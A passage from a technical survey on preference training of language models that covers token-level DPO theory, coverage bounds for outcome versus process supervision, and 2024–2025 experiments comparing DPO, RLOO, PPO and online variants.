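In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss with each token, not the whole response, as an action. Suppose that each token earns an unknown reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and that the policy pays the KL penalty token by token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total, rewards minus penalties, that any policy can earn from the text $s$ onwards. It satisfies the soft Bellman equation

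$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{y_t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. This one is "soft" because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials takes the place of a maximum, and it approaches the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by the exponential of its advantage divided by $\beta$. Taking logarithms gives

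$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token, and the right side is its advantage under the optimal policy. When one adds this up over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Such a sum is called telescoping, and only the value of the prompt survives:

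$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(x).$$

This value equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the bandit derivation. It cancels from the margin in the same way, which gives the DPO loss.

The token-level version adds an interpretation of each token's log-ratio. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a partial response is $V^*(s) = \beta \log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta})$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from there. For the failed solution to the shirts problem, this gives the following implicit rewards at the exact optimum:

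| Step | Chance before and after | Advantage under the reference model | Implicit reward, $\beta = 1$ | Implicit reward, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts cost $60 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount of $0.60 | 0.5, 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.46 | −0.16 |
| Total of $59.40 | 0.1, 0 | −0.1 | −0.16 | −0.77 |

So a DPO model that reached the optimum would assign credit to individual steps without any step labels. At $\beta = 1$, it would assign most of the blame to the slip. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy is so much better than the reference model that it would correct the slip more than 99.9% of the time. The slip then does little harm, and most of the blame goes to the last line, where the error could still have been corrected but wasn't. Both assignments are correct because the harm a token does depends on which policy writes the rest of the response.

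### Token rewards that preferences cannot tell apart

Suppose a function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every text, and change the token rewards to

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, the sum telescopes again and the total reward of every response to the same prompt changes by the same amount, so the preferences also stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any token reward is equivalent, in this sense, to $\beta \log \pi - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for some policy $\pi$. DPO can therefore represent the preferences and optimal policy of any token reward.

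Every partial text has exactly one history, so any way of moving credit between the tokens of a response without changing the totals is a case of potential-based shaping. For text, the theorem therefore shows only that DPO can match any set of response totals, which the original DPO paper had already shown.

The theorem also doesn't show that a trained model assigns credit correctly. In the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always optimal for some token reward, but this is also true of a model with random weights. Whether the credit is right depends on whether that reward resembles the one behind the annotators' choices, which they leave to the training data. They also show coloured examples in which a trained model picks out incorrect words in a summary, but these are observations of one model and don't follow from the theorem.

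A finite set of pairs leaves much undetermined about individual tokens, because each pair constrains only its margin, the difference in reward between its two responses. If a rejected response contains one wrong fact, only other pairs can show that the fact caused the rejection, and they must contain the fact and the words around it in different combinations.

### Coverage

The number of responses needed depends on coverage, which measures how well a dataset represents the situations a new policy would meet. For example, a corridor might have ten rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. Every door has its own hidden reward, and a visitor learns only the total at the end. The goal is to evaluate a policy of always going left, using data from visitors who chose doors at random.

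Each left door appears in half of the recorded walks, so the new policy uses it twice as often as the data do. But only one random walk in 1,024 goes left ten times. The coverage is therefore 2 if one compares single choices and 1,024 if one compares whole walks. (A higher number means worse coverage.) In symbols, let $d^\pi(s, a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $d^\pi(\tau)$ the probability that it produces the complete sequence $\tau$, known as a trajectory. The two measures are

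$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{s, a} \frac{d^\pi(s, a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s, a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\text{data}}(\tau)}.$$

State-action coverage is never larger than trajectory coverage, and it can be exponentially smaller.

### The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that good state-action coverage is enough for both process supervision, which gives a reward for every decision, and outcome supervision, which gives one reward for the whole trajectory. Researchers had commonly assumed that outcome supervision needed good trajectory coverage.

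They start from $n$ trajectories, each with only its total reward $R$, and fit a model $\hat r$ of the reward for single decisions by making its sums match the totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2.$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of decisions in a trajectory, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. Totals lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the fitted model then satisfies, for every policy $\pi$ and up to a constant factor,

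$$\big| J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi) \big| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of the policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is what the fitted model predicts. A trainer can fit $\hat r$ on half of the data, use it to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and then run any offline method designed for process supervision.

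The corridor shows why this works. Visitors reach the second room through either door of the first and then choose at random. If a fitted model overrates the first room's left door relative to the right one, underrating a later door could cancel the error within some walks. But no single correction to the later doors can cancel it both for visitors who came through the left door and for those who came through the right, so the error shows up in the totals. The general proof applies this argument at every state that appears often enough in the data.

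Solving the bound for $n$ shows that about $H^3 C_{\text{sa}} / \varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithms, are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. Process supervision also needs at least $C_{\text{sa}} / \varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, so outcome supervision increases the requirement by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon. Jia and colleagues conclude that any performance gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information. Still, $H^3$ is a thousand for ten decisions and a billion for a thousand decisions, although the true requirement may be lower than this bound. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) simplify the proof for deterministic settings such as text generation and reduce the dependence on $H$.

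### Why the theorem offers less for text

In the corridor, 1,024 different walks pass through the same ten rooms. But a language model's state includes everything written so far, so each state uniquely identifies the tokens before it, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes in its derivation. Ten two-way choices therefore lead to 1,024 different texts. The last state-action pair is the whole response, so state-action coverage is also 1,024.

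The argument about cancelling errors also fails. A reward model for text can overrate one opening and underrate the words that follow it, without changing how it rates the words that follow any other opening. Only the assumption that similar texts earn similar rewards rules this out, and the strength of that assumption depends on the network.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO. They show that its shortfall from the best KL-penalised reward is at most of order

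$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi} C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the range of the total reward and $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training could produce. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators almost always prefer the better response, their choices contain little information about how much better it is. Earlier analyses of DPO used trajectory coverage, so the improvement can be exponential, but the paper says that for token-level text the two kinds of coverage essentially coincide. The gain applies to tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

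Coverage can still be good when responses are long. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the target policy writes only the reference model's correct solutions, in the same proportions. Then the target policy is $1/p$ times as likely as the reference model to write each one. For the shirts problem the coverage is 2, and would still be 2 if the solutions were 10,000 tokens long. The KL penalty also limits this ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to write a given response, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Coverage becomes exponential in length when the target is a specific text, or when the reference model almost never succeeds.

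Good coverage of the target policy isn't enough for DPO. The bound above takes the maximum over all policies in $\Pi$, including bad ones that concentrate on responses absent from the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to keep training away from such policies. They replace the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with a function that penalizes large departures from the reference model more heavily. The resulting method, χPO, needs an amount of data that depends only on the coverage of the policy it has to match. χPO still treats each response as one action, so fixing this weakness of DPO doesn't require credit assignment within the response.

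### Why advantages are safe as process rewards

A trainer can use outcome labels to score individual steps by restarting the model from partial solutions and counting its successes. The score can be a Q-value or an advantage. The Q-value, $Q^\mu(s, a)$, is the expected reward if the model takes step $a$ after partial solution $s$ and some policy $\mu$ finishes the response. The advantage, $A^\mu(s, a)$, is the Q-value minus the expected reward before the step. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the total advantage produces the best policy for the original task, whatever $\mu$ is, and that maximising the total Q-value may not.

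In text generation with a single reward $R$ at the end, the advantages of a response telescope and add up to $R - V^\mu(x)$, so their sum ranks responses to the same prompt exactly as the reward does. Unlike Q-values, advantages are a potential-based shaping of the reward, with potential $\Phi = V^\mu$.

Suppose a problem is worth 0.6 points for a partial answer and 1 point for a full solution. The policy $\mu$ tries each route half the time. It always completes the partial answer when it tries that route, but it completes only 10% of its attempts at the full solution and scores 0 on the rest. The value of the prompt is therefore 0.35.

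| Response | Q-value, step 1 | Q-value, step 2 | Total Q-value | Total advantage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Completed full solution | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 1 |

Training on Q-values would favour the partial answer, because it counts twice how easy that answer is for $\mu$. It would also reward padding, since each harmless extra step in a promising solution earns another high Q-value. The problem arises only when the trainer sums Q-values over a response. Q-values and advantages give the same ranking of two possible next steps after the same text.

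### Where totals stop being enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much data outcome supervision needs. When each decision earns between 0 and 1 and the outcome is the sum, about $H^4 C_{\text{sa}} / \varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, and some problems need $H^4 / \varepsilon^2$. With a reward for every decision, the known minimum is $H^3 / \varepsilon^2$. The hard problem in their proof is a corridor with two choices per room. Its layout is easy to learn, so the extra factor of $H$ comes only from seeing the total instead of each reward. Jia and colleagues' $H^3$ is not a better result, because their totals go up to 1 while Ren and Xie's go up to $H$, so the same $\varepsilon$ is a stricter requirement for Ren and Xie. Preferences between trajectories need the same order of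 data, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also finds a moderate gap, for the different task of training a verifier to check chains of reasoning. Under a condition called chain non-redundancy, training with outcome labels requires more examples than training with step labels, by a factor that grows as $n / \log n$ for chains of $n$ steps. The measured factor was 6.7 for chains of 20 steps.

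Learning can take far more trajectories when the outcome is all or nothing. Suppose one door in each room is right, and a walk scores 1 only if every door was right. Ren and Xie prove that learning a good policy can then require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with state-action coverage of 2. Random visitors to a 20-room corridor succeed about once in a million walks, and a failure doesn't show which door was wrong. With a label for every door, a handful of walks would be enough to identify the right ones.

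This result is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the outcome is a sum of rewards for single decisions. The all-or-nothing task fits that form if each state also records whether every door so far was right, and the final step gives a reward of 1 if they all were. But random visitors then reach the end of the corridor with every door right only once in $2^H$ walks, so the coverage is $2^H$ and Jia and colleagues' bound becomes exponential too.

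A mathematical proof is an all-or-nothing task of this kind, and its text records the whole history. How hard proofs are to learn from outcome labels depends on how good the reference model already is. A model that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99, independently, succeeds 37% of the time. Its own successes cover the target policy with a coefficient of 2.7, so the exponential barrier disappears. If the model gets each step right only half the time, it almost never produces a correct proof, and outcome labels are useless.

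RLOO generates its own data, so the problem becomes exploration rather than coverage. In this setting, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome rewards are again almost as good as process rewards, provided that some single dataset could cover all candidate policies well. Their algorithm deliberately tries whatever could still be good given the data so far. RLOO doesn't do this, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

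The same paper constructs a class of problems in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from a reward for each decision, even though there are only two decisions. The rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers through a simple formula. A learner who sees both rewards can use the formula and needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, but one who sees only their sum needs a number exponential in $d$.

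### Finding an early error

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether a particular step contains an error. The model of reasoning tracks the meaning of the text so far and ignores its wording. Good and bad partial solutions can lead to similar continuations, so each further step blurs the difference between them. If at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of the statistical difference survives each step, and the difference starts at $\Delta^2$, then detecting an error at step $t$ of $H$ with total error probability $\epsilon$ takes at least

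$$n \geq \frac{(1 - \epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H - t}\, \Delta^2}$$

outcomes. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, an error more than about 110 steps before the end is undetectable. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32 steps. Doubling the data at $\eta = 0.9$ extends it by fewer than seven.

Emadi places this case outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage here grows exponentially with the horizon. The two papers also measure different things. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's expected reward, and a mistake that is hard to detect from outcomes barely affects that reward, because it barely changes the outcomes. At $\eta = 0.9$, a mistake 100 steps before the end can shift a 50% chance of success by at most about 0.08 percentage points. A trainer who only wants correct answers from the current policy loses almost nothing by missing it.

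Such a mistake can still matter in two ways. First, later failures may be hiding its effect. If every error is fatal, $\eta$ equals the policy's accuracy per step, and a policy with 90% accuracy completes 100 steps about three times in 100,000. Fixing an early step hardly helps this policy, but it could determine whether a policy that had learned the later steps succeeds. The locked corridor has the same problem, with worse odds at each door.

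Later steps may instead repair the damage, so that the response reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. If the trainer wants valid reasoning, outcome labels are the wrong measurement, and someone has to check the steps. Emadi finds that not every step needs checking, because an intermediate check helps with the steps just before it in the same way that the final outcome helps with the last steps. When all steps blur the difference equally, evenly spaced checks work best. To keep the amount of data from growing exponentially, the number of checks has to grow at least as fast as $H / \log H$, which is almost in proportion to the length of the solution.

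## Experiments comparing DPO, RLOO and PPO on human preference data

In 2024, several research groups compared DPO, PPO and RLOO on human preference data and ranked them differently. Such data ought to suit methods that treat a whole response as one action, because the responses in these experiments were often only a few dozen tokens long, so each score covered far less text than it would in a long mathematical solution. The groups mostly used models released in 2023, and their rankings are now out of date. The reasons they disagreed are still useful, because most of them have little to do with how a method treats tokens.

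### RLOO against PPO and DPO

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on two datasets. In TL;DR, annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and in HH-RLHF they chose between an assistant's replies. The group trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on both datasets and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on HH-RLHF only. For each combination of model and dataset, the methods started from the same fine-tuned model, and the online ones used the same reward model. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answer with the dataset's reference summary or preferred reply. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

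| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama | Tokens per reply, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
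| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO came first in every column. RAFT samples several responses and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest score. It discards the others, which probably explains why it did worse than RLOO with the same number of samples. It also depends heavily on picking the right response. RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's when Ahmadian and colleagues added large random errors to the scores.

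With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small gaps in the table mean little. On HH-RLHF with Pythia, RLOO did almost 4 points worse with four samples than with two, which the theory doesn't predict.

### The closest test of the one-action view

RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of treating a response as one action, because the two methods differ in several other ways. PPO also uses a value network, a clipped importance ratio and a parameter $\lambda$, and RLOO samples several responses to each prompt.

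The fairest comparison is between REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline and the token-level policy gradient, which is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without the importance ratio or clipping. On TL;DR, REINFORCE had a win rate of 70.7% and the token-level method 70.4%. On HH-RLHF, REINFORCE was ahead by 1.5 points with Pythia and 3 points with Llama. None of these gaps, taken alone, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

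Even this pair doesn't isolate the choice of action, because that choice alone wouldn't change the gradient. REINFORCE uses a running average as its baseline, while the token-level method uses a learned value for each partial response. The token-level method also leaves out the KL penalties of earlier tokens. Both changes should reduce noise, but neither produced a visible benefit. So the experiment is evidence that a value network wasn't worth using on this task, which is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that modelling partial responses is unnecessary.

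A second experiment varied $\lambda$ in PPO, using Llama on HH-RLHF. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each reduction, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore seems to have hurt more by adding bias from the value network's errors than it helped by reducing noise. A more accurate value network might have reversed this result.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that noise mattered so little because a fine-tuned language model usually concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. After the first token of a reply, their Llama model put about 60% of the probability on the single most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Gradient noise comes mainly from uncertain tokens, so a 60-token reply has rather few sources of it. This argument is weaker for a 10,000-token response, which has many more uncertain tokens even if each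 token is equally predictable.

### Was PPO well tuned?

PPO's replies on HH-RLHF with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, whereas every other method averaged at least 39. GPT-4 picked the more helpful reply, and a single short sentence will usually lose that comparison. Among the online methods, win rates here rise almost perfectly with reply length, from PPO at the bottom to RLOO and RAFT with four samples at the top. The win rates are not adjusted for length, so part of the ranking may reflect how much each model wrote.

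Something seems to have gone wrong with PPO in this run. The token-level policy gradient also treats each token as an action and trains a value network, yet its win rate was 20 points higher. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, so the most likely cause is a poor value network combined with a $\lambda$ below 1. The group tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but chose the same rate for every method, the lowest they had tried. The extra attempt therefore didn't help RLOO, but PPO might have needed a lower rate or other changes.

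### Two studies that put PPO ahead of DPO

Two months after the RLOO paper, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO is not superior. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF with each method and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' replies. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. They also tested an iterative form of DPO, in which the model generates new responses and a reward model labels them. This narrowed the gap to 36% for PPO and 28% for DPO.

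Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's earlier poor results partly to weak implementations. They improved theirs by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. They tested it on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Before reinforcement learning, their fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Basic PPO cut this to 18.0%, while the improved version raised it to 44.4%.

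On HH-RLHF, however, the same improvements made little difference. A reward model not used in training gave basic PPO an average score of 0.706 and the improved version 0.718, both well above DPO's 0.611. So these three techniques can't fully explain PPO's poor result in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments.

The Allen Institute's *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested the methods more broadly, on 11 benchmarks covering skills from coding to safety. It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO as for the reward model that guided PPO. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, by a small but statistically significant average of 0.7 points.

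PPO's advantage was uneven. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where the DPO model was much more likely to produce harmful text. On the other four datasets, the safety scores were less than a point apart. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem, even without an example to copy, so some of the gain in reasoning may not have come from better credit assignment.

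The choice of data made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. DPO models trained on 14 different datasets had average scores between 51.5 and 61.0, a range more than ten times as large as PPO's average lead.

All three studies used HH-RLHF, so their results on it can be set side by side:

| Study | Model | Measure | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama 7B | Wins against the dataset's preferred replies | 32.0% | 61.9% |
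| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Wins against the dataset's preferred replies | 57% | 55% |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Tülu 2 13B | Average benchmark score | 57.9 | 57.8 |

The two groups' win rates for DPO are fairly close, even though the groups used different base models and may have counted ties differently, but their win rates for PPO differ by 25 points. Together with the 16-token replies, this contrast makes problems with tuning PPO a more plausible explanation of the 2024 result than a general weakness of token-level methods.

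### Fixed pairs and fresh responses

In all of these comparisons, DPO trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO and RLOO trained on new responses generated during training. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this difference through coverage. They treat the whole response as one action for both kinds of method, so the gap they find can't come from credit assignment. Suppose that the learned rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. Then the shortfalls from the best possible policy are at most of order

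$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{all}} \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) = O\big(C_{\text{near}} \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The coefficient $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy gives a response and the probability that the reference model gives it. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the same maximum taken only over policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, so it is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$ and can be much smaller.

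Online training has a better guarantee than DPO because it applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, moving away from the reference model can increase the reward by at most $2R'$. The KL penalty for a policy that maximises the objective can't exceed that gain, so its divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$, a limit that DPO doesn't have.

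Xu and colleagues give a small example of how DPO can fail. The reference model writes two responses with probability 0.5 each and never writes a third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the annotator preferred the first response to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the second response has probability zero, even if the policy writes the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. PPO would avoid the third response because the penalty for it is infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail this way even when its implicit rewards are accurate on average for the reference model's own responses.

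They tested a partial remedy called HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss and its fixed pairs. It also samples from the current policy to calculate the KL penalty, and these samples don't need labels. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still below published results for PPO on the same task, so the better penalty closed only part of the gap.

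### The same loss, trained online

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a cleaner test by training Pythia models on TL;DR with the same DPO loss and changing only the pairs. For offline DPO, they used the human preference pairs. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. The reward model was trained on the same human pairs and started from the same checkpoint as the policy. With the same settings and number of updates, online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

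This is odd, because the online version learned from no additional human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that both approaches produce the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They then test several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the result, which is evidence against the idea that more samples simply make optimisation easier. They also doubt that the KL penalty explains the whole gap, since DPO's loss contains the same penalty in both conditions. That argument isn't conclusive, because DPO's penalty acts only on the training responses, which differed between the conditions.

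One of their own experiments suggests that the source of the responses does matter. When they built the offline dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the annotator, a round of online DPO from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. Online DPO did better again when they sampled from the model that offline DPO had produced.

They find most support for the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, a simple reward model can be learned from limited data and then used to search for a policy that scores well, whereas offline DPO has to learn the policy directly. As evidence, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out its best summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

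In their measurements, an ordinary reward model, which scores the finished response as a whole, predicted held-out human preferences most accurately. A version that had to express its score as a sum of token log-probabilities was less accurate, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model, was the least accurate. This is relevant to the one-action view because, with the same data and nearly the same network, scoring the response as a whole worked better than adding up token scores.

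### Online DPO against GRPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model generates new training responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on user requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored several responses to each request, and DPO trained Llama on the best and worst. Offline DPO used responses the starting model wrote before training. Semi-online DPO refreshed the model that writes the responses every 5 or 10 updates, and online DPO refreshed it after every update.

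They compared these with a simplified GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the response length and makes a single update on each batch. Apart from the KL term, this is RLOO up to a constant factor, so the experiment is close to a direct comparison of DPO and RLOO with both trained online.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
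|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test models on open-ended requests, and the AlpacaEval win rates here are corrected for response length. Online DPO scored 12 to 30 points higher than offline DPO, depending on the benchmark and judge. Online DPO and GRPO differed by at most 8 points, and their order reversed on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. The same online DPO model's AlpacaEval win rate also differed by 23 points between judges, so the absolute scores are not very reliable.

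Every DPO run used the same loss and the same reward model to rank responses, so the gain came from continuing to train the model on its own recent responses. Refreshing these responses every 10 updates worked nearly as well as refreshing them after every update on three of the four measures. Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar pattern on automatically scored mathematics problems.

These results affect how to interpret DPO's 11-point deficit to RLOO on TL;DR in 2024. RLOO learned from summaries it generated during training, while DPO learned from existing preference pairs, so running DPO online might have closed much of the gap. Since both methods treat a whole response as one action, the deficit is not evidence about that choice.

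### Social bias as a test of alignment

A win rate measures whether a judge likes a model's answers, but developers also want other things from preference training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) examined in *Aligning to What?* whether such training also reduces bias against African Americans. They trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF with DPO, RLOO and ORPO, an offline method that doesn't need a reference model.

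To measure covert bias, they gave the model pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and asked it to describe the speaker. For each personality trait $t$, they calculated the average of

$$\log \frac{p(t \mid \text{tweet in African American English})}{p(t \mid \text{tweet in Standard American English})}.$$

A score of zero means that the dialect makes no difference. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with explicit racial labels.

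Before training, the model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. All three methods left this covert pattern largely intact, although overt associations changed more easily. DPO raised the covert scores by 0.175 on average, which makes a trait about 19% more likely for African American English relative to Standard American English. But the increase was nearly the same for every trait, so the differences between traits barely changed. Fine-tuning the model on example answers before DPO cut the average change to 0.053. Training for three epochs or on other preference datasets made little difference to the covert pattern.

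This result doesn't show that the one-action view is at fault, because Barnhart and colleagues didn't test PPO or any other token-level method, and they updated only a small set of added weights instead of the full model. RLOO also learned from different feedback than DPO, since its scores came from an outside reward model. A simpler explanation is that the preference data contain little information about dialect. If annotators never compare how a model treats speakers of two dialects, dividing their judgements more precisely among tokens won't add that information.

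Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which was trained much more extensively, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike. But it had a different bias, associating the great majority of traits with Standard American English.

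## Measurements of which tokens DPO rewards, and attempts to correct them

Win rates measure how good a trained model's answers are, but not whether the model learned which words made the preferred answers better. DPO makes this easy to examine, because a researcher can compute the implicit reward of every token in a text and see which ones stand out.

### Planted errors in a summary

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues examined the implicit rewards that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model assigned to individual tokens after they had trained it with DPO on TL;DR's summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, a Reddit user posted about asking for a salary of 38k to 45k at an interview and being offered 38k for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and coloured every token of both versions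 by its implicit reward. The wrong salary and the wrong position stood out. The other tokens, including those between the two errors, kept roughly the rewards they had in the correct summary, so the first mistake didn't lower the rewards of all the tokens after it.

The model was trained without token-level labels, so the example suggests that DPO can learn to distinguish between tokens even though it gives every token in a response the same coefficient. Averaging over many pairs should produce this effect. However, Rafailov and colleagues show only a few examples from one small model, describe the result as qualitative and call for a larger study.

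The example also has a confound, because the planted error is improbable as well as wrong. After a post that mentions 38k, the reference model would hardly ever write 250k. DPO changes improbable tokens the most, so it may have made such tokens even less probable whether or not an annotator would object to them. A fairer test would also plant correct words that are just as improbable, such as unusual synonyms.

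Rafailov and colleagues have a second, less direct piece of evidence. If a DPO model's probabilities encode the values of partial responses, searching for the most probable response also searches for the one with the highest reward after the KL penalty. They tried this with beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. With five candidates, win rates on 256 test posts rose by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, as one would expect from over-optimising an imperfect reward. However, beam search can also help models that were not trained on preferences, so some of this gain may not come from DPO.

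### How noisy the token rewards are

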